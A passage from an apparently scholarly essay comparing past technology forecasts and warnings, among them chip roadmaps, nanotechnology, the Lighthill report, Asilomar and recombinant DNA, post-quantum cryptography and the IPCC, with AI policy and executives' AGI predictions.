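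The predicted dates proved more accurate than the predicted methods. SEMATECH demonstrated equipment for 0.35-micrometre chips by the end of 1993. The planners of 1987 had considered using X-rays to print these chips and had not foreseen that an existing optical method would be good enough. The industry accepted this only in 1994. Chip makers later moved faster than planned. The 1994 roadmap projected 0.07-micrometre features for 2010, but Intel was selling chips of roughly that generation by 2006.

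The roadmap's contribution to this progress is hard to measure. By 1995 the industry's productivity had been rising by 25 to 30% a year for nearly three decades, so most of the trend came before any shared plan. The roadmap may have kept the trend going as the engineering became harder, but there is no comparable chip industry that worked without one to test this against.

The last edition of the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap came out in July 2016, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016). The trade publication HPCwire reported that the roadmap predicted shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021, but that Moore's law would continue for some time because manufacturers could still stack transistors in layers.

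The association stopped sponsoring the roadmap five years before the expected limit, partly because fewer companies were taking part. *2023 IRDS Perspectives* (2023), from the engineers' organisation IEEE, notes that the cost of a new factory had passed $1 billion. Few companies could still afford to compete at the frontier, and a handful of firms can deal with their suppliers directly. IEEE runs a successor to the roadmap, which covers whole computing systems, including software, according to Semiconductor Digest.

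### Nanotechnology without the assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler forecast that nanotechnology would lead to "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would position other molecules one at a time. They could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected cheap goods and machines that repair human cells, but he also warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

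The officials who turned nanotechnology into a public programme made more modest promises. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, proposed a national initiative to the White House in 1999 and later helped run it. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells in size, and he admitted that some of the goals might take 20 years or more. The initiative began with a little under $500 million a year. Supporters also had a figure for the economic benefits, the foundation's forecast of a $1 trillion world market by about 2015.

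Drexler's assemblers embarrassed many of these supporters. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, argued that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build complicated things with molecular machines. Smalley objected that the cell's machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

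In their last published exchange, in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. The two men sincerely disagreed about the chemistry, but each also had a stake in the dispute. Smalley had founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, and Drexler's reputation rested on molecular assemblers. Researchers who depended on public money also had good reason to keep grey goo out of the discussion.

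That same month President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The final Act instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible as a way of making things. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, and chemists were already doing this in simple forms. The National Research Council's study, published in 2006, found that nobody could reliably predict how far such manufacturing could go, and recommended experiments.

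The programme therefore retained the promises of new materials, better medicine, economic growth and American leadership, but dropped the assemblers. Some of the more distant vision survived in the Act's provisions on ethics, which list the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that researchers must consider. Congress passed these provisions 22 years before it ordered defence officials to study AGI.

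The Act also required research on ethical, legal and environmental questions and asked for public input, for example through citizens' panels. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up two centres for the social study of nanotechnology, in Arizona and California. David Guston, who developed the idea of anticipatory governance, directed the Arizona centre. The centres' social scientists could study and advise laboratories but had no power to stop a project.

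By the early 2020s federal agencies had spent more than $40 billion on the initiative, but nobody had built an assembler. The market would reach a trillion dollars if one counted the full price of every phone or car with a nanoscale component, but the materials themselves are worth far less. The initiative has probably lasted partly because its promise of progress across many industries is difficult to disprove.

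### The Lighthill report

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis (Galanos, 2023), follows such promises through seven decades of documents. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019.

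By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council had doubts about artificial intelligence research and asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review it. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill says he agreed to describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He submitted the report in 1972 and the council published it the next year.

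Lighthill approved of using computers for practical automation and for studying the brain, but he dismissed the work that was supposed to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. A program that works with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in an ordinary room. He concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

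The report was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he had believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Rivalries among senior researchers at Edinburgh, the leading British centre, had also damaged its case. Jim Howe, who worked there, recalled that the council knew how badly they got on. One of Galanos's interviewees, who was at Edinburgh when Lighthill was preparing the report, thought that people exaggerate its effect and that some of its criticisms came out of these rivalries. The council did print replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), including one by Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who later called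 the affair "an outrage".

The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Galanos quotes, writes that because of the report, leading groups such as Edinburgh's were nearly dismantled and researchers left for the United States. People in the field call such a loss of money and confidence an "AI winter". Galanos considers the term misleading because the loss was largely British. American researchers went on developing expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and some British researchers continued their work under other labels.

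Lighthill was right that the promises were too optimistic. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, almost 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. But his report was a worse guide to what might eventually work, and a sound judgement about the next five years is not enough to decide which research to abandon for good. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in the year the council commissioned the report. He worked on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, and could not find a job in Britain when he finished. He moved to North America, and neural networks are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Better British funding might not have brought this forward by much, since the method needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1970s.

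### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes that answered it

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could draw inferences and converse with their users. It spent about $400 million. Japanese firms had already taken much of the world market for cars and electronics, so officials elsewhere took the plan seriously.

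The project's most effective publicist was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, an American pioneer of expert systems who attended the conference at which the ministry announced it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could dominate the next age of computing. McCorduck later estimated that the book sold half a million copies, including pirated ones. Feigenbaum also testified to Congress, where he called reasoning machines the "manifest destiny" of computing and suggested a national centre to develop them. Some researchers said that he and McCorduck had written the book to increase his research budget. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, on whom Galanos relies for much of the American story, say that computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little" while Congress treated him as a prophet.

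DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Robert Kahn, who designed it, wanted the money for other reasons, believing that computers would transform society and that advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined. Robert Cooper, who led the initiative with him, doubted that Japan would dominate computing as it had dominated stereos and cars, because much of the Japanese project dealt with the Japanese language. But he expected others to believe the forecast, and so saw the Japanese project as a "potential political lever" for new American funding.

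The plan followed the cycle in which people convert promises into requirements. Military applications would determine what the AI had to do, those requirements would determine the design of the computers, and that design would determine the chips. An earlier draft had stated that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule. DARPA paid Teknowledge, a company, almost $2 million to develop software for building expert systems in many fields. The company produced useful software, but no all-purpose expert system. Speech recognition improved while computer vision disappointed, and the parts were never combined as Kahn had planned. Japan's project had the same trouble combining its parts, though McCorduck credits it with training a generation of young researchers.

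Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and cost about £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money. Because of the Lighthill report, the programme's organisers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One of Galanos's interviewees remembered that AI researchers hated the name, "but we still took the money". Lighthill himself endorsed the programme because it was tied to industry.

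Galanos suggests that Alvey largely escaped a reputation for failure because its organisers had promised less in the name of AI. But confidential sources said a key figure had covered up the programme's failings in a written assessment. A programme's reputation evidently depends on what its promoters promised and who writes its history, as well as on what it achieved.

### What researchers say about overpromising

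Many of the specialists Galanos interviewed disliked exaggerated promises but saw them as part of getting funded. One described a psychologist who wanted to use a small robot with autistic children. Colleagues had told him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices. But the social scientists reviewing proposals for his university's internal competition would not let his through without that promise.

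Another interviewee thought that the famous predictions of AI's founders were "motivational statements", meant to attract people to the field, and that politicians were mistaking similar statements about newer methods for forecasts. This interpretation is generous to the founders, since Simon and Newell gave a deadline and said they expected to meet it.

A third interviewee told Galanos how robotics and AI became a British funding priority. He said a senior colleague happened to sit next to the science minister, David Willetts, on a train to London while Willetts was working on a paper about seven great technologies, and that the list had grown to eight by the end of the journey. Willetts did publish *Eight Great Technologies* in 2013, with robotics and autonomous systems among them. But the story is second-hand, and Galanos could not establish whether the meeting happened by chance.

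Galanos's interviews are better evidence of how researchers understand funding than of why ministers made particular decisions. For the discussion of promises, Galanos relied mainly on people with at least 20 years in the field, some of whom were recalling events from decades earlier. Their memories may also affect how they interpret new forecasts. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that researchers in the older, rule-based tradition remember the AI winters and have often criticised claims that AI threatens human existence.

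### What recurs, and how AI today differs

| Programme | Foreign competition | Date attached to the promise | Promoter who also advised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor roadmap | Japan | A year for each chip generation, to 2010 | Moore |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Japan and Europe | $1 trillion market by about 2015 | Roco, a government official himself |
| Strategic Computing | Japan | Results within ten years | Feigenbaum |

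Rivalry helped secure funding for all three programmes, while the forecasts had more influence on how people spent it. Congress might have ignored Feigenbaum if it had not been worried about competition from Japan. But it might have responded to that competition with a programme that had little to do with AI if people like Feigenbaum had not made their forecasts.

Dated targets worked for chips because the industry had more than 20 years of measurements and everyone could agree on what a 0.35-micrometre feature was. Strategic Computing had deadlines but no comparable trend, and no clear test of when an expert system was general enough. Current AI forecasts fall between the two because they have measured trends but no agreed threshold for AGI.

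Governments have relied on a technology's promoters for advice because they often know the most about it. Choosing an outsider does not guarantee impartial advice, as Lighthill's review shows. He had no AI grants to protect, but he had firm views about the purpose of research, and his client had let him know what it hoped to hear.

Today private companies have most of the money and much of the knowledge. One of Galanos's interviewees had already said of IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, that its techniques were not revolutionary but no university could have afforded to build it. In the 1980s DARPA paid for the research, so it could inspect the results and stop the funding. The chip industry's planners published their roadmaps free worldwide, whereas Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR reviewed.

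If a government received a report like Lighthill's today, it could cut its research grants, but this would barely affect frontier developers. It would need legislation to slow them and access to their models and records to check their forecasts. Another difference is that the earlier programmes were meant to speed up a technology, while many of the new public bodies exist to test AI or limit its dangers. Of the programmes described here, only nanotechnology's small centres for social research had a similar purpose.

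## Technical warnings that became safeguards

Public bodies have gone further than nanotechnology's advisory centres when scientists warned of a specific danger. In the 1970s, the main US funder of biology restricted gene splicing before it had hurt anyone. In 1992, governments signed a climate treaty before their scientific advisers could say they had detected human influence on the climate. Governments are now replacing encryption that no existing machine can break.

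### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. A bacterium that carries this recombinant DNA makes a new copy each time it divides. Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, Robert Pollack, a teacher there, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and contacted Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz later found a much easier way of joining DNA, but she sterilised the resulting molecules instead of putting them into bacteria.

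Other researchers used her method with material that seemed safer. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, got bacteria to copy recombined DNA, and by October they and John Morrow had done the same with frog DNA. The experiments were now easy enough for many laboratories to repeat. Worried scientists at a conference in the summer of 1973 wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

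In an open letter published in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

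Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH created the committee in October 1974, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). This is unusually good evidence that a warning influenced an institution, because the signers described the body they wanted and its tasks, and got it within three months. It also suggests that van Lente's cycle can work for warnings as well as promises. Once the funders accepted the danger was possible, laboratories had requirements to meet and a new body had a protected place.

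About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They had very little data, and *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledges that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The scientists nevertheless agreed that most of the research should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The rules would be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. Laboratories needed little more than white coats and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking for minimal-risk work, but air locks, filtered exhaust air and showers at the exit for high-risk work. A few experiments still had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

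The most original idea at Asilomar was to make the bacteria part of the containment by using strains too weak to live outside a laboratory. The NIH guidelines of 1976 combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. The middle biological level required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, so about ten would survive a spill of a billion.

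The guidelines were not law. The NIH funded most of the research and could enforce them by withdrawing its money, but it had no such power over private companies. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by NIH official Bernard Talbot, counts 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977. None reached the floor of either chamber. Some towns acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier work while a board of residents with no prior knowledge of recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions.

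By then the fears were fading. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered most containment levels and exempted the safest experiments from its guidelines. It also added a procedure for further changes, and officials then revised the guidelines about every three months.

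The lack of such a procedure in 1976 had been a serious oversight. LeRoy Walters served three terms on the advisory committee and wrote the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. In it, he writes that proposals to relax the rules could look like attempts to break them. Fredrickson observes that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since nobody could measure the danger of prohibited experiments. Even so, Walters estimates that research was delayed by no more than two or three years in total, which he considers reasonable given how little anyone knew in 1975.

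The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee outlasted the forecast that led to its creation. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers were among those who proposed abolishing it, but the NIH kept it, and in the mid-1980s it began reviewing gene therapy. It kept its power to approve experiments until 1997.

According to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Most of these experiments took place after the NIH had relaxed its rules. The record is therefore much better evidence that the original danger was small than it would be if the strict rules had stayed in force, because those rules might have prevented harm.

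### The dispute over who set the agenda

The scientists who wrote the rules also decided which issues the rules would cover. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by setting aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of gene splicing. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but Yi reports that they did not invite him.

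In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argue that this narrowed the debate to "the risks that scientists know best". The participants thought mainly about laboratory leaks, so they did not discuss deliberately releasing modified organisms or how these might affect farmers and food supplies. Those questions arose later in the long international dispute over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

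Berg answers that the scientists had about three days and one urgent question, whether experiments already planned would make people ill. The other problems seemed far off, and he expected others to deal with them when they became imminent. He adds that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and could report what they liked. In his view, the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, even though this set back their own work somewhat.

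His point about urgency is fair, but some of the problems that seemed distant arose quickly. In 1980, five years after Asilomar, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. It is also not clear that weapons were a remote concern. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons as one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting.

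Some of the people who issued the warning also stood to profit from the technology. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter of July 1974. That November Stanford applied for a patent on their basic technique, and few of those who met at Asilomar three months later knew about it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Cohen said he would not gain personally from the patent, and later argued that Stanford could use it to promote safety by requiring companies that bought licences to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi doubts that the patent controlled much. In 1977 researchers at Boyer's university, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified and carried on for weeks after discovering the mistake.

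The rules also influenced the technology. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory of the highest containment level. Genentech avoided this requirement, and gained an advantage over its competitors, by paying chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. In 1978 it announced that it had produced insulin in bacteria.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Walters accepts that separating the two jobs has advantages in principle, but he believes the arrangement worked because the same agency controlled both the funding and the rules.

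### Encryption and the quantum computer

Most secure communication on the internet depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening. It is safe because ordinary computers would take far too long to do certain calculations, such as finding the two prime factors of a number with more than 600 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer, which stores information in the quantum states of particles or circuits, could do these calculations quickly if anybody built one large and reliable enough.

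In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose algorithms that would resist attacks by quantum computers. It received 82 proposals, and researchers spent years publishing attacks on them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024. The competition let experts test the safeguard thoroughly even though no quantum computer could yet break existing encryption.

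The reason for acting early is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced this to a rule. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation should act now if

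x + y > z.

The last message sent under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret for x years, until year x + y. If a machine that can break that encryption arrives before then, someone can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose the machine is 15 years away and migration takes seven. A payments company whose data must stay secret for two years needs nine years in total, so it can wait six years before it starts. A hospital that must protect its records for 25 years needs 32, so it should have started 17 years ago. Even a record it sent nine years ago must stay secret for another 16 years, one year longer than the old encryption will last. The hospital cannot recall anything an eavesdropper has already copied, but the sooner it finishes migrating, the fewer records will be exposed.

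Governments have used this reasoning to set deadlines for replacing encryption. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the most common forms of today's public-key encryption after 2030 and disallowing all the vulnerable algorithms after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in 2025 to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The European Union's 2025 roadmap sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk systems. The White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems.

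The 2035 deadline for replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break seems to reflect how fast large organisations can replace their systems as much as any forecast, and it does not mean that officials expect such a computer in 2035. A message sent under the old encryption in 2034 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has such a computer before 2044, so the owners of long-lived secrets have to move first.

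Estimates of when a quantum computer will be able to break standard encryption still vary widely. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a standard key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits running for less than a week. IBM's largest chip in 2023 had 1,121. Better methods alone cut the number of qubits required twentyfold, so a forecaster who watched only the hardware would have missed most of the change. In 2015 Mosca put the chance of a code-breaking machine at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, 32 experts gave an average chance of between 19% and 34% within ten years, depending on how their answers are interpreted. If the time an organisation needs to replace its encryption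 and the time its data must then stay secret add up to ten years, that range is roughly the chance that the machine arrives in time to expose its data, and the organisation can use it to decide what to do without knowing the arrival date.

### Climate projections that governments approve

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research but does none of its own. The United Nations' weather and environment agencies founded it in 1988, and its members are 195 governments. Every few years, hundreds of scientists write a long report without pay from the panel, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. For the 2021 report on climate physics, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

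The authors then write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates review it with them line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. Delegates can ask to reword or remove a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report.

Governments find it hard to dispute a text in climate negotiations when their own delegates have approved every line of it. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990, informed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992. The panel thought it would probably take a decade or more to detect the human effect on the climate unequivocally. The treaty was already in force when delegates met in Madrid in 1995 to approve the next report. They argued at length over the adjective for human influence and settled on "discernible".

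Consensus slows the reports and leads to some omissions. A full cycle of reports takes five to eight years. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, because the groupings might have affected who had to cut emissions in later negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which few ministers read.

Most of the panel's projections are conditional: the panel estimates how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions and leaves the choice of path to governments. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues relied on this conditional form in 2020 when they checked 17 projections that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 matched after the team corrected for emissions and other influences that had differed from the modellers' assumptions.

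### Which likenesses to AI hold

| Warning | Who bore the cost of precaution | Could anyone check the forecast? | Did those who issued it profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly the researchers, through delay | Yes, by experiment, within a few years | Some did, from the technology itself |
| Quantum code-breaking | Every organisation that has to replace its encryption | The size of machine needed, yes; its date, only by waiting | Some sell quantum computers or help with migration |
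| Climate change | Energy producers, consumers and taxpayers | Yes, over decades | Little, beyond research grants |

AI most resembles recombinant DNA in that many of the people warning about the technology are also developing it. In both cases, the feared harm was possible but undemonstrated when the first warnings came. The critics' point also applies to AI, because developers invited to define the danger may choose the dangers they know how to measure.

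The comparison is weaker where money is concerned. In 1974 nearly everyone doing these experiments worked at a university and depended on public grants, and the moratorium covered two types of experiment for less than a year. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no public funder could have enforced it, and the leading companies kept training new models. The executives who issue AI warnings already run companies, while Boyer didn't start his until almost two years after signing the letter. Berg doubted that his model would work for disputes "beset with economic self-interest".

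Mosca's rule applies only partly to AI. A government does need time to build safeguards before a capability arrives, and a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot get them back, just as the hospital cannot recall its intercepted records. But owners of encrypted data already have a tested replacement for their encryption, while nobody has a safe substitute for advanced AI that a ministry could order its suppliers to install by 2035.

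The most serious difference is that AI forecasters have no agreed physical model. For climate, a simple approximation gives the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone:

warming ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration, C the new one, and S the warming from each doubling. The IPCC's best estimate of S in 2021 was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A rise from 280 to 420 parts per million therefore leads to about 1.8°C in the long run, or between 1.5 and 2.3°C across the range. Scientists argue about S, but they agree on what it measures and on the physics behind it. Quantum forecasters likewise disagree about dates while sharing a precise account of what the machine must do.

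AI forecasters have no accepted formula for judging from the trends they measure whether AI could replace a researcher or cause a disaster. An assessment that needed every government's approval would take years and would probably use vague wording wherever there was disagreement. The International AI Safety Report borrows the idea of a shared scientific assessment from the IPCC but leaves the final text to its authors.

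AI most resembles biology in 1975, when the participants at Asilomar also had to guess at the risks of recombinant DNA. Biologists could replace those guesses with measurements within a few years because the organisms they were worried about stayed the same. A strain of *E. coli* that was harmless in 1977 was still harmless in 1978. AI developers release more capable models every few months, so a finding that one model is safe is weak evidence that the next one is. A government that copied the NIH guidelines would need to include their revision procedure from the start and make it as easy to tighten the rules as to relax them.

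## What studies of policy documents and company texts show

Governments began publishing national AI strategies several years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Talking AI into Being* (2021), Bareis and Katzenbach compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found almost the same story in all four, in which AI is inevitable and will transform society. Other scholars have since studied manifestos, chief executives' essays and academic papers in a similar way, and several conclude that forecasts have narrowed what governments are willing to consider. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, though parts of it are probably right.

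### National AI strategies

Bareis and Katzenbach collected 14 documents published between July 2017 and June 2021, five from the United States and three from each of the other countries. They included any document that a government had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, so the collection includes a Chinese development plan, a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and a summary of a White House meeting with industry.

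Bareis and Katzenbach read the national AI strategies without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how they fitted together as a story. The strategies first present AI as a complete break with history, or as the latest in a line of great inventions. They then claim that foreign rivals are already moving, so a country that hesitates will lose prosperity and security. In the words of a German strategy, "the fast beat the slow". The story ends with the claim that the country needs strong leadership because nobody knows the outcome. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership fits badly with the opening, because it is hard to see how leaders could steer a force they have just described as unstoppable.

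Governments attached very different plans to the story. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and on values close to those of the country's constitution, while the French wanted AI to improve medicine and transport and spoke of human flourishing. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American companies. China's government hoped to use AI to monitor public feeling and get early warning of threats to social stability. A shared story with different national plans fits the theory of sociotechnical imaginaries. The American version survived a change of president, although the only evidence is a single announcement from the Biden administration.

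A government that expected little from AI had no reason to write a strategy for it. Because the study selected AI strategies, its documents were almost certain to treat AI as important, so their similarity is less surprising than it first looks. Bareis and Katzenbach also leave open whether the story is specific to AI. They suggest that the same scheme might fit nanotechnology or quantum computing, which would mean that governments tell this story about any technology they want to fund.

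Bareis and Katzenbach's most ambitious claim is that governments lock themselves in. Once leaders have put money and reputation behind a promise, they come under pressure to deliver it and find it hard to turn back. This is plausible, but Bareis and Katzenbach set out to study the structure of arguments more than funding or regulation, and they did not measure whether any programme became harder to stop. They also accept that lawsuits, public resistance or the fall of a government can interrupt the process.

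### Chief executives' essays and statements

Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* in September, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, followed in October. Barkett identified four techniques that both men use:

- They distance themselves from hype before making enormous promises. Amodei complained about executives who talk like prophets, then predicted a doubling of the human lifespan.
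- They describe AI as the next stage of human progress. Altman reduced decades of rival research programmes and huge investments to three words, "deep learning worked".
- They concede risks without changing their predictions. Altman compared people worried about their jobs to a lamplighter who could not have imagined today's prosperity.
- They make their companies seem essential while leaving out revenue, investors and competitors. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice.

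Because rival companies have good reasons to sound different, Barkett takes the resemblance as a sign that the techniques come partly from the companies' shared position, and not just from their leaders' personalities. Two essays are limited evidence for this. Both belong to the same genre, and Amodei could have read Altman's before publishing his own. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the resemblance, and that he has no similar company without the pattern to compare them with. He suggests looking at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

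The third technique is the hardest to identify. Barkett counts a concession as genuine if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can speed up, including slow experiments and missing data. He then guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and remained open to 1,000 years of progress in that time. Barkett considers the numbers decorative because they didn't come from a model. Another reader could reasonably say that the limits narrowed his forecast, since without them he would have had no reason to stop at a factor of ten.

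Belsunces Gonçalves examines why AGI's promoters so rarely have to answer for their predictions. He uses the term "deep hype" for promises too distant to check, and sorts statements by AGI's leaders into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The uncertainty about meaning has produced some odd definitions. He cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

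Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters benefit from presenting AGI as near enough to justify investment and light regulation, yet far enough away that nobody can hold them to account. His best evidence is the dates they give. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would end in early 2030 and five thousand in mid-2038. A month later Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, a prediction that hardly any outcome could contradict. However, one of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples does not fit his argument. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. People can score that forecast along with Legg's others if they agree on a definition of AGI.

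The statements are a weak sample. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing them and says he used ChatGPT to help find some of his material. He also makes an important dating error by placing the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The Institute published its letter on 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have prompted it.

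A deeper problem with his claim about regulatory capture, the steering of rules towards the industry they are meant to govern, is that it is hard to imagine what an executive could say that would count against it. He treats Altman, who warned senators about AGI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulation, as serving one anti-democratic programme, which suggests that both asking for rules and fighting them count as capture.

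### Manifestos, public debate and academic papers

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups with very different views. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates technology and free markets. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalised communities to decide what researchers build, with a right to refuse. The paper compares what future each text describes, who it says will win and lose, how it fits AI into the history of science, and how much it says people can still change.

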